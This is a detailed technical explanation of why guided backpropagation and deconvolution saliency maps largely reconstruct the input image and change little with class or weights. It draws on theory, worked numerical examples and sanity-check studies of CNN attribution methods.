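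These comparisons were all visual. The paper describes the guided reconstructions as more accurate, but it shows only pictures from a handful of photographs and doesn't measure accuracy. The extra deletions could account for some of the cleaner look, because a map that is mostly zero looks tidy even if the wrong pixels remain. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which applies a variant of the method to a network that predicts a photograph's orientation, notes that the guided map has many more zeros than the gradient.

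Grün and colleagues reached the same conclusion about VGG-16, also by eye, from two photographs. They also compared guided maps from four networks on pictures of a wombat and a space shuttle. The networks with lower error rates, from AlexNet at 41.8% to ResNet-101 at 23.4%, seemed to have more sharply focused maps, and Grün and colleagues suggested that such pictures help to explain why some architectures perform better. The evidence for that is thin, because the four networks also differ in depth, filter size and stride, each of which changes how a backward signal spreads over the pixels.

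### What a value in the map means

Springenberg and colleagues state that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and call the result an "imputed version" of one. Papers that apply guided backpropagation still often write its result as a derivative. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which uses the method on heart recordings, defines its map as ∂z_c/∂S, the derivative of a class logit with respect to the input signal. It then computes the map with a modified chain rule, so the result is not that derivative.

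In a ReLU network, guided backpropagation deletes the backward signal at every unit where that signal is negative. This has the same effect as holding the unit's output constant, so a guided map is the gradient of an altered network in which those units are frozen at their current values. Which units are frozen depends on the input image and the output under study, so two guided maps generally describe two different altered networks. No single function is known to have all of these maps as its gradients.

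Even for one photograph, the values depend on how the network is wired. Take these two networks, which compute the same function:

- f(x) = ReLU(x)
- g(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

At x = 1, both f and g have output 1 and gradient 1. In g, the signals 2 and −1 arrive at two separate hidden units. Guided backpropagation deletes the −1, so x gets a score of 2 in g and 1 in f. The true gradient can't differ between f and g, because the chain rule gives the same result for any two differentiable descriptions of one function. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls this property implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey list deconvolution and guided backpropagation as lacking both this property and completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output or to its difference from a reference output. In g, multiplying the score by the input gives 2, twice the output.

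A guided value of 2 doesn't mean that the output rises by 2 for each unit increase in the pixel. A reader also can't conclude that a pixel with twice the guided value of another contributed twice as much to the score, or compare the brightness of maps from two networks. A value of zero may mean that the pixel has no effect, or that its effect runs through a ReLU where guided backpropagation set the gradient to zero.

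*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection* gives a more modest and more defensible reading, in which the map is high at pixels that, if increased, would increase already-active units that help keep the output high, all the way up the network. This describes which paths from the pixels to the output are selected, but not how much weight they carry relative to the deleted ones. Whether the selection differs much between classes is a separate question.

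### What the software changes

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements deconvolution and guided backpropagation with the same code and one flag to choose between them. It works as follows:

1. Search the network for modules of type `torch.nn.ReLU` and attach a hook to each one. A hook is a small function that runs when the backward pass reaches the module and can replace the signal there.
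2. Ask PyTorch for the ordinary gradient of the chosen output with respect to the input.
3. At each hook, set negative values to zero. For guided backpropagation, the hook starts from the signal after PyTorch has applied the usual ReLU rule. For deconvolution, it starts from the signal before that rule.
4. Remove the hooks.

In the example with four units, the signal is (−1, 4, 2, −3) before the usual backpropagation rule and (−1, 0, 2, 0) after it. Deconvolution sets the negative values in the first vector to zero, which gives (0, 4, 2, 0), and guided backpropagation does the same to the second, which gives (0, 0, 2, 0). Convolution and pooling layers need no hooks because their ordinary gradients already do what deconvolution requires.

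The search in step 1 can miss ReLUs. A PyTorch programmer can write a ReLU either as a module (a named part of the network) or as a call to `F.relu`. The function computes the same output, but a hook has no module to attach to. According to its documentation, Captum does not override gradients properly in this case.

GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, is affected. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, a call to `F.relu` follows every convolution, and there are no ReLU modules. A PyTorch forum user noticed this in *Absent ReLU Layers in Pretrained GoogleNet?*, after printing the network's parts and finding no ReLUs, although the same kind of listing showed AlexNet's. If someone asks Captum for a guided backpropagation map of this GoogLeNet, step 1 attaches nothing and step 2 returns the plain gradient. Captum raises no error and still prints its usual message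 about setting hooks on ReLU activations, because it prints that message before it searches for ReLU modules.

The same thing happens in a network that has no ReLUs of any kind. In the forum thread *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a user applied Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a coarser class map, to an EfficientNet with the Swish activation (also called SiLU). The code ran and produced a strange picture. The user suspected the missing ReLUs and replaced Swish with ReLU, which gave a black square. After retraining the network with ReLUs, the user got a picture much like the first. Part of the problem was the display code, which clipped values it should have rescaled. The user could not tell from the picture whether the guided rule had run.

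When a network implements some ReLUs as modules and others as function calls, Captum applies the guided rule to the modules and the ordinary rule to the rest. The resulting map is neither the plain gradient nor guided backpropagation as published. Comparing the map with the plain gradient exposes the problem only if Captum applied the guided rule at no ReLU, which makes the two identical. To detect a mix, a user has to read the network's forward code and check that every ReLU is a module.

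Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* defines a replacement ReLU whose backward function applies both sign tests. The documented formula passes a signal only if z > 0, while the code deletes it only if z < 0, so the code lets a positive signal through when z is exactly zero.

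## Why the pictures look like the input image

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation start from one chosen unit or logit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that changing this choice hardly changes the picture, although it should. A theory published two years later explains much of this result. Under certain conditions, the backward pass rebuilds the input image from the network's filters, whichever class it starts from.

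### The starting unit hardly matters

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were on and which positions held the maxima at each pooling layer. They kept this record fixed and ran the backward pass from three starting points: the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a mixture of all the layer's units with random non-negative weights. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from the last layer before the class probabilities.

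This is a problem for anyone who uses the pictures to find out what a unit responds to. A reader can often guess what a feature map responds to from the nine photographs that Zeiler and Fergus selected for it, without any backward pass. If another unit would have produced much the same pictures from those photographs, the pictures add less evidence than they seem to.

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much of a photograph the record of ReLUs and switches contains by training networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output. They took the technique from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) and added parts of the record as an extra input. With the whole record, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the ReLU record alone. They compared the record to the phases of a Fourier transform, which give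 the positions of the waves that make up an image but not their strengths. An image rebuilt from the correct phases and random strengths still shows the original's edges.

They also built eight versions of the backward pass by combining four rules for ReLU with two for pooling. Edges appeared only in versions that deleted negative backward signals. Adding the forward ReLU test made the pictures sharper. The switches mattered least. A version that applied both ReLU tests but sent each pooled value to the centre of its window still produced a recognisable image, arguably crisper than the one from ordinary deconvolution with switches.

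This ranking differs from the one in the reconstruction test, where switches alone gave 36% lower error than the ReLU record alone. The rankings can differ because the reconstruction test used a trained network, which can learn to use any information it receives, while a fixed backward rule can only add and subtract filters. The theory explains why the signs matter so much when filters are added together.

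### How random filters rebuild a patch

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) studies an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Both layers have random weights. Guided backpropagation on this network produces a recognisable copy of the input photograph. If a saliency map showed the network's learned weights, as the linear approximation implies, every map from this network would be noise.

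Take one patch of the image and write its pixels as a vector y. The layer has N filters w₁, …, w_N, and filter i is active if wᵢ · y is positive. Let vᵢ be the weight from filter i at this position to the chosen logit. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The backward pass returns a sum of filters to the patch, each multiplied by its vᵢ, and the three methods differ only in which terms they delete:

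- The gradient adds vᵢwᵢ over the active filters.
- Deconvolution adds vᵢwᵢ over the filters with positive vᵢ, active or not.
- Guided backpropagation adds vᵢwᵢ over the active filters with positive vᵢ.

Split each active filter into a part that points along y and a part at right angles to y. The right-angled parts point in all directions equally often, because the normal distribution favours none, so they average to zero. The parts along y are all positive, because a filter is active only if its product with y is positive. If we count inactive filters as zeros, the average filter is therefore

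(c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch vector. The weights vᵢ also average to zero, but only as long as the negative ones are included. With the negative ones set to zero, their average is c / √(2π).

The filters and the backward weights are independent, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. For guided backpropagation, this average is (c² / 2π) · y / ‖y‖, a scaled copy of the patch y. The weights vᵢ differ between logits but have the same average, so with enough filters every logit produces the same copy.

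Each of the other two methods has one factor that averages to zero.

| Method | Average backward weight | Average filter | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Along the patch | Zero |
| Deconvolution without pooling | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | Along the patch |

When the average is zero, the map contains only random deviations from zero, so it looks like noise. Nie and colleagues extend the result to deep random networks by showing that the signal reaching the first layer still behaves approximately like independent normal weights with mean zero.

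### An example with three filters

Suppose a patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0), and three filters of length 1 are active, at angles of 0°, 45° and −45° to y. The filters are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and their backward weights are 1, −1 and 1.

The gradient is (1, 0) − (0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) = (1, −1.41). The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the patch is 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Guided backpropagation drops the second filter and gives (1.71, −0.71), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the patch.

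For a second class with the opposite backward weights, −1, 1 and −1, the gradient reverses to (−1, 1.41), and its cosine with the patch becomes −0.58. Guided backpropagation keeps only the 45° filter, so the cosine of its result with the patch is 0.71. The guided results for both classes therefore have a positive cosine with the patch, even though the gradients are opposite. The two guided results still differ visibly with three filters, but with hundreds, both would be close to the patch and therefore to each other.

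Deconvolution also includes inactive filters. Suppose there are three, at 135°, 180° and −135°, with backward weights 1, 1 and −1. For the first class, deconvolution adds (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1, 0) to the guided result, which makes the total exactly zero.

The guided result leans towards the patch even when the weights aren't random. Its dot product with the patch is the sum of vᵢ(wᵢ · y) over the terms it kept, and both factors are positive in every term. So if the first layer has no biases, a guided map never has a negative dot product with the input image, whatever the weights in later layers. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the gradient's dot product with the input is the logit, which can be negative. When the weights are random, the parts of the guided result at right angles to the patch also cancel, leaving a copy of the patch.

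### How close the copy is

Nie and colleagues state the result for a whole image as s ≈ x, where s is the guided map and x is the photograph, but their proof gives a sum of overlapping patches of the photograph, each divided by its own length. This sum is proportional to the photograph only if all patches have the same length and the borders, where fewer patches overlap, are ignored.

Patches in real photographs, treated as vectors of pixel values, differ in length. For example, a row of pixels 4, 3, 0.4, 0.3, cut into two patches that don't overlap, is reconstructed in proportion to 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6. Each patch keeps its pattern, but the second becomes as bright as the first. A guided map from a random network should therefore resemble a photograph with its local brightness evened out and its shapes and edges still easy to recognise.

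How closely the picture copies the input also depends on the number of filters. Nie and colleagues cite a bound in which the number of filters needed is proportional to the number of weights in each filter divided by the square of the permitted error. For a 3 × 3 filter on three colour channels, which has 27 weights, they say an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters.

### What max-pooling does for deconvolution

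Without pooling, deconvolution averages over both active and inactive filters. With max-pooling, the switches send the signal mostly to active units, so deconvolution has nearly the same formula as guided backpropagation.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, the deconvolution picture was noise. After they added a max-pooling layer, it showed a recognisable cat. Guided backpropagation showed a recognisable cat with and without pooling, and the gradient was noise both times. In a random VGG-16, which is much deeper and has pooling throughout, deconvolution and guided backpropagation both reproduced fine details of the photograph.

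The two methods don't match exactly. In a window with no activity, the signal still goes to an inactive filter, and when all four responses in a 2 × 2 window are positive, three receive nothing. More filters reduce the random error in a guided map but don't remove these mistakes. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mistakes might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution pictures.

The finding also fits the experiments of Springenberg and colleagues. In their network without pooling, guided backpropagation gave clear pictures, but deconvolution gave no recognisable pictures from the higher layers. *Inverting Visual Representations* likewise calls the locations of the maxima crucial for deconvolution. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not need these locations because they applied the forward ReLU test, which selects the active filters directly.

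### Why 64 filters beat 70,000 hidden units

In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every value in the image, so the "patch" is the whole image. The same argument applies, but each filter has many more weights. A 7 × 7 filter on three colour channels has 147, while a fully connected unit has 12,288 even for a small image of 64 × 64 pixels.

Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the size of the hidden layer in convolutional and fully connected networks. They reduced the image to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network to keep the computation manageable. Even with 70,000 hidden units, its guided backpropagation map was worse than the map from a convolutional network with 64 filters. On the full-size photograph, a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

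Filter length cannot be the whole explanation, because by the cited bound alone, the fully connected layer should have done better. It had almost six times as many units as weights per unit, while the convolutional layer had fewer than half as many filters as weights per filter.

Two other effects of local connections probably account for the difference. First, the patches overlap. The filters moved in steps of two pixels, so most pixels belonged to about twelve patches, and each patch gave a separate estimate with its own backward weights. Second, dividing by each patch's length brings faint parts of a photograph up to the same strength as bright ones. A fully connected layer divides only once for the whole image, so faint parts stay faint and the noise hides them.

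The recognisable pictures therefore depend on the convolutional architecture as well as the ReLU rule. The same rule can produce noise from the same photograph in a network without local connections.

### Changing the class, and changing the decision

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and chose two logits at random for each. They computed a map for each logit and measured the distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels). On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation, both in a random VGG-16 and in a trained one. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

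The small distances are good evidence that the two modified methods ignore most of the difference between classes. The large distance for the gradient is weaker evidence that the gradient explains classes well, because two unrelated patterns of noise are also far apart, and the gradient changed just as readily in the random network, where the classes had no meaning.

This may also resolve a disagreement with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in the pictures when the starting unit changed, even for the plain gradient. They compared pictures by eye, and their gradient maps were blurry patches over the main object. Two such maps can cover the same object and look alike while most of their pixel values differ, and a pixel-by-pixel distance detects those differences.

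In a second test, Nie and colleagues added a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a panda, which made the trained VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the deconvolution and guided maps stayed almost the same. A method that copies its input would produce this result, since the input had barely changed. The test used only one photograph, but the result agrees with the measurements on 10,000.

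Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same insensitivity in a version of LRP that distributes relevance only through positive weights. For each photograph, they produced maps for the top three classes and for a random group of ten classes, and the maps were almost identical. They attributed this to the record of active ReLUs and pooling positions. That record is the same for every class, and it determines which pixels can receive relevance.

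The ReLU masks and pooling switches don't fully explain the insensitivity to class, because the gradient passes through the same masks and switches and still changes with the class. They limit where the signal can go but don't determine its values. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) also disputes that they cause the insensitivity. Averaging with positive weights is a better explanation, and it would also affect the version of LRP that Gu and colleagues tested.

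Their remedy works under either explanation. They compute a second map for "everything except this class", subtract it from the first, and keep the positive differences. The part that all classes share cancels out, and what remains shows where the chosen class received more relevance than the others.

### What training adds

A trained network recovers only part of the photograph. Its first-layer filters mostly detect edges and don't cover all directions evenly, so some patches activate none of them. Suppose the only filters are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which respond to brightness differences between two neighbouring pixels. The patch (10, 5) activates the first filter and comes back as a multiple of (1, −1). The patch (5, 5) activates neither and comes back blank, so the picture shows edges but not uniform brightness.

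Guided maps from a trained VGG-16 resemble the output of a simple edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared them with a detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, but the guided maps left out parts of the background.

To find out which layers remove the background, they loaded trained weights up to a certain layer of VGG-16 and left the later layers random. More of the background disappeared as more convolutional layers had trained weights. Loading trained weights beyond the first layer of the fifth convolutional block made almost no difference, even in the fully connected layers, which make the final separation between classes.

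They also took the fully trained network and randomised one layer at a time:

- With a random first layer, the picture became blurred.
- With a random layer in the third block, it was sharp but kept much of the background.
- With a random layer in the fifth block, it was sharp and had no background.

In these tests, earlier convolutional layers affected the picture more than later ones did. A trained ResNet-50, which has connections that skip over layers, gave similar results, except that its pictures had grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that the skip connections cause these textures, but did not analyse them.

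Their explanation of class insensitivity in trained networks has a gap, because two units can have the same weights in a different order and still depend on different features. They plotted the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that the two distributions had nearly the same shape, and concluded that the backward signals from any two such units are almost the same. In the three-filter example, however, backward weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, 1, 1 have the same distribution but give gradients in different directions. The distances measured on 10,000 photographs support the conclusion better than the plotted weights do.

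Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that the filtering in trained networks retains useful information. They used maps from AlexNet as starting points for a segmentation program on 4,276 photographs and measured how much the resulting outlines overlapped the true outlines of the main objects.

| Starting map | Overlap with the true outline |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% |
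| Deconvolution | 48.3% |
| The same blurred blob for every photograph | 46.3% |

The network had not been trained on 230 of the 445 object categories in this test, so the gradient and guided maps must carry some information about objects in general, not just the training classes. However, much of the score comes from the segmentation program, as the result for the blob shows. The guided maps look sharper than the gradient maps but scored no better.

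### Alignment beyond one layer and one method

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, generalise the argument to a family of methods that includes guided backpropagation, LRP and RectGrad, a stricter version of guided backpropagation. They identify negative filtering as the feature these methods share. Each method stops negative signals from passing back, so it combines the weights of active units with positive coefficients, and the result points in roughly the same direction as the layer's input.

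In a deep network, this happens repeatedly, which Zheng and colleagues call cascade alignment. The signal leaving the top layer is biased towards that layer's input, the activations of the layer below. Those activations are never negative, so the signal tends to be positive where the lower layer was active, and the next ReLU deletes less of it. Each lower layer then biases the signal towards its own input, until the signal reaches the pixels.

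The theory requires the weights to be isotropic, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction. The normal distribution is one example, but the proof doesn't depend on its bell shape. Without isotropy, the guided map can fail completely to copy the input. Suppose that every weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that no pixel is negative. Every filter then responds positively to every patch that isn't entirely black, so the average active filter is 0.5 at each pixel, and the guided map would be the same flat grey for any such photograph. Zheng and colleagues tested the role of isotropy by comparing pictures from networks with normal, ring-shaped and uniform random weights.

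They also compared randomising weights with removing them, which should have different effects under the theory. A random filter can replace a trained one because it also points partly towards the patch whenever it is active. A removed filter contributes nothing, and if all the filters that respond to some pattern are removed, no other filter restores it. A picture that changes little when weights are randomised may therefore still depend heavily on which units are active.

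Units with large activations should also contribute more to the copy than units with small ones, because the part of an active filter that points along the patch equals its activation divided by the length of the patch. In the three-filter example, the filter at 0° has an activation of 1, and the other two have activations of 0.71. Zheng and colleagues examined units with large and small activations separately.

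### Is the picture related to the decision?

Nie and colleagues conclude that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partially recover the input image, and that this recovery is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues use much the same mathematics but conclude that the picture shows the information the network used to decide.

Pictures from random networks are weaker evidence against the second reading than they seem. A random network hasn't learned to discard anything, so it passes on nearly all of the photograph, and a picture of what it passes on should show nearly all of it. During training, the convolutional layers learn to discard background, and the guided maps then show less of it. The maps wouldn't change this way if they had nothing to do with the network's processing.

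If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, the stripes should matter more for "zebra" than for "elephant". *When Explanations Lie* compared explanations of the network's answer with explanations of the logit of a randomly chosen class. The maps were almost identical for guided backpropagation and most other modified backpropagation methods. A map that barely changes between the two animals cannot show what the network used to tell them apart.

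*When Explanations Lie* also points out that these maps emphasise contours, although networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The comparison with edge detectors suggests that the contours appear because first-layer filters respond to edges and the backward pass adds up those filters. Contours would dominate the picture even if the later layers made little use of them.

Zheng and colleagues support their reading with two tests. One checks whether the highlighted information is sufficient for the decision, and the other uses backdoored networks, in which a planted pattern controls the predicted class. The sufficiency test is weak for a method suspected of copying its input, because a perfect copy would contain enough information for any decision the network could make about the image. Backdoors are a better test because the experimenter knows which small part of the image controls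 the answer.

The evidence suggests that guided maps, and deconvolution maps in networks with max-pooling, show roughly which patterns in the photograph pass through the convolutional layers. This is a narrower claim than either reading makes. The pictures are related to the network's decision, which depends on those patterns. But the same patterns are available to every class, and the pictures show little about how the network weighs them. This applies mainly to pictures that start from the class scores. Units in the middle of a network may influence their pictures more, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the insensitivity was strongest in the deepest layers. For example, the feature map that Zeiler and Fergus traced to grass is hard to explain as plain copying.

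Two similar pictures can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the gradient and a family of LRP rules as distributions over the paths from an output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such distributions. When the experimenters randomised a network's weights layer by layer, this distance separated the trained network from the randomised ones even where their pixel maps looked alike. The study didn't cover guided backpropagation, but it shows that adding up the paths into a picture can discard information about the network that the backward pass contains.

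## Whether the pictures change when the network's weights do

A network's weights hold what it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers makes the network's answers worthless, so a map that explains those answers should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build two tests that can be run on any attribution method. Guided backpropagation did badly on both, and researchers have since disagreed about how much that proves.

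### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random values. The cascading form starts with the top layer, which produces the logits, and works down one layer at a time until the whole network is random, drawing a new map for the same image after each step. The other form randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

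The second test randomises labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained new networks on it. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. They had learned no real relation between images and labels, so their maps should differ from those of normally trained networks.

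For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomised in 17 blocks. For both tests, they used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They compared maps with four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree
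- the same correlation after removing the minus signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small windows, and is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones
- the correlation between the two maps' edge directions, counted in cells of 16 × 16 pixels

Dropping the signs can greatly change the rank correlation between two maps. For example, (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1, but their absolute values are both (3, 2, 1), which gives a rank correlation of 1.

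### The results, and a bug

The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests, as did the map from Grad-CAM, a method that marks coarse regions using the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. In another example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's bone age from X-rays, and its guided map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the same network with entirely random weights.

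Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, both maps still showed the shape of a bird, because both methods multiply by the input, which preserves the outline whatever the gradient is. Their correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

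The result for guided backpropagation was overstated. Nie and colleagues had already randomised single layers and shown that the early layers affect the guided picture. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf also got guided maps that differed from the ones Adebayo and colleagues had published. They confirmed a bug in the earlier code, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomised.

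In their own runs, the guided map still did not change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. So the corrected finding is that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, not to all weights. This is still a serious failure for explaining a classification, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

In the label test, the guided maps changed visibly. But for the network trained on shuffled labels, they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could take such a map for a sensible explanation. This is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the test with random weights. A network that memorises a label for every picture still has to use the strokes to recognise the picture, so a map that marks the strokes isn't necessarily wrong.

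### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector needs no training data and no classifier, so its output can't explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had also changed least in the tests. Because an edge detector also draws a bird's outline, a map showing that outline may not explain the answer "bird", even though the outline looks like a good reason.

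To explain where the edges come from, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU, and an output that sums all the responses. Each pixel's derivative in this network depends only on which of the units around it are active. For example, if a row of pixels is 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 and the filter weights are 1 and −2, the responses are −9, −9, 7 and −1. Only the third unit is active, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1, −2, 0). It is nonzero only where the brightness drops, even though the weights weren't chosen to find edges.

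This explains why maps from convolutional networks contain edges, but not why guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed. Every unit in the small network receives a backward signal of 1, so the guided rule deletes nothing and both methods give the same map. They differ only when some backward signals are negative.

### Why positive relevance forgets where it started

Adebayo and colleagues reported failures only for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. "When Explanations Lie" extended the test to many other forms of modified backpropagation, including deconvolution and several versions of LRP, and almost all of them failed. In the same paper, Sixt and colleagues proved why one group of these methods fails.

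The group uses the positive-only LRP rule, which hands relevance down in proportion to positive contributions and ignores negative ones. One step of this rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each of two units divides its relevance between two units below. The first sends them 0.8 and 0.2 of what it holds, and the second sends them 0.4 and 0.6. As a matrix, with one column per upper unit, this is

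Z = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Let the explanation of one class start from (1, 0) and that of another from (0, 1), and suppose every layer has the same matrix.

| Layers crossed | First class | Second class | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) | 0.993 |
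| 4 | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.999 |

Both classes approach (0.67, 0.33). The explanations started at right angles and are nearly the same after four layers.

According to the theorem, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector c. Such a matrix has the form c γᵀ, and multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c times the number γᵀv. The choice of class affects only that number, which sets the map's brightness and sign. Programs usually rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the differences in brightness.

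The proof treats the columns of a non-negative matrix as vectors that span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix makes each new column a non-negative combination of the old ones, so the new columns lie inside the cone and the widest angle between them can't grow. To show that the angle shrinks to zero, Sixt and colleagues assume that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The second condition excludes cases such as the identity matrix, which passes each unit's relevance to a single unit below without mixing.

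Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix [1 −1; 1 1] rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so its columns stay at right angles no matter how many times the matrix is multiplied by itself.

Convolution slows the convergence. A 1 × 1 filter doesn't mix positions, so relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions gradually. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the feature maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters can connect most of the grid.

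The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, and real networks have few. But in a simulation with random matrices arranged like the layers of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the columns of a product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast to a single direction. After seven multiplications, the columns differed in direction only by rounding error.

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation. The method uses negative as well as positive weights, and what it deletes depends on the signal, so no fixed matrix describes the deletion step. For example, the step turns signals of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, which sum to 1. If the signals are added first, their sum is 0, and the step leaves it at 0. A matrix would give the same total both ways. For this method, Sixt and colleagues point to the image recovery that Nie and colleagues described.

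### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by randomising the backward signal instead of the weights. They replaced the relevance at a high layer with a vector of random normal numbers and passed it down by the method's usual rules. They did the same with a second random vector and computed the cosine between the two results at every layer. If the cosine approaches 1, the lower layers receive the same pattern whatever signal starts at the high layer. The measure also works for guided backpropagation, although no single matrix describes that method.

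The test used 200 images, with five random vectors each, in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small colour images. Every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although one LRP variant converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for positive-only LRP was within a millionth of 1, so the failure doesn't require a deep network.

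When they compared maps for the correct class and a random class, the SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The same two groups appeared when they randomised weights from the top down. (Positive-only LRP sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map when the last layer was random, so they also compared the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.)

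Including negative relevance helps only if there is enough of it. LRP-αβ multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. It still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps became noisy.

A mixed version of LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed its maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The fine detail inside each region stayed the same because the convolutional layers still converged.

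Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids convergence by mixing positive and negative relevance. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blurred image, and passes back separate positive and negative scores. Negative relevance that crosses a negative weight becomes positive and is added to the positive scores. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The negative scores then pass only through negative weights, and the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so the theorem also applies to these scores.

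### A task on which guided backpropagation passes

An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network probably marks the digit, and the map for a random network may mark it too, because the picture contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that similar maps here may be due more to the task than to the attribution method. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single, centred object.

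They designed tasks in which training should change which parts of an image a network uses. In one, they deleted half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation map highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from a random network's map.

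The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes and the other from a different group. Their positions were random, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. After a ResNet-18 was trained to about 77% accuracy, its guided maps had positive scores only on the espresso. Maps from the same network before this training, and from a network with random weights, had positive scores on both pictures.

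This is good evidence that guided maps can depend on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld published only example pictures, without similarity scores, but the espresso example is hard to explain as mere copying of the input.

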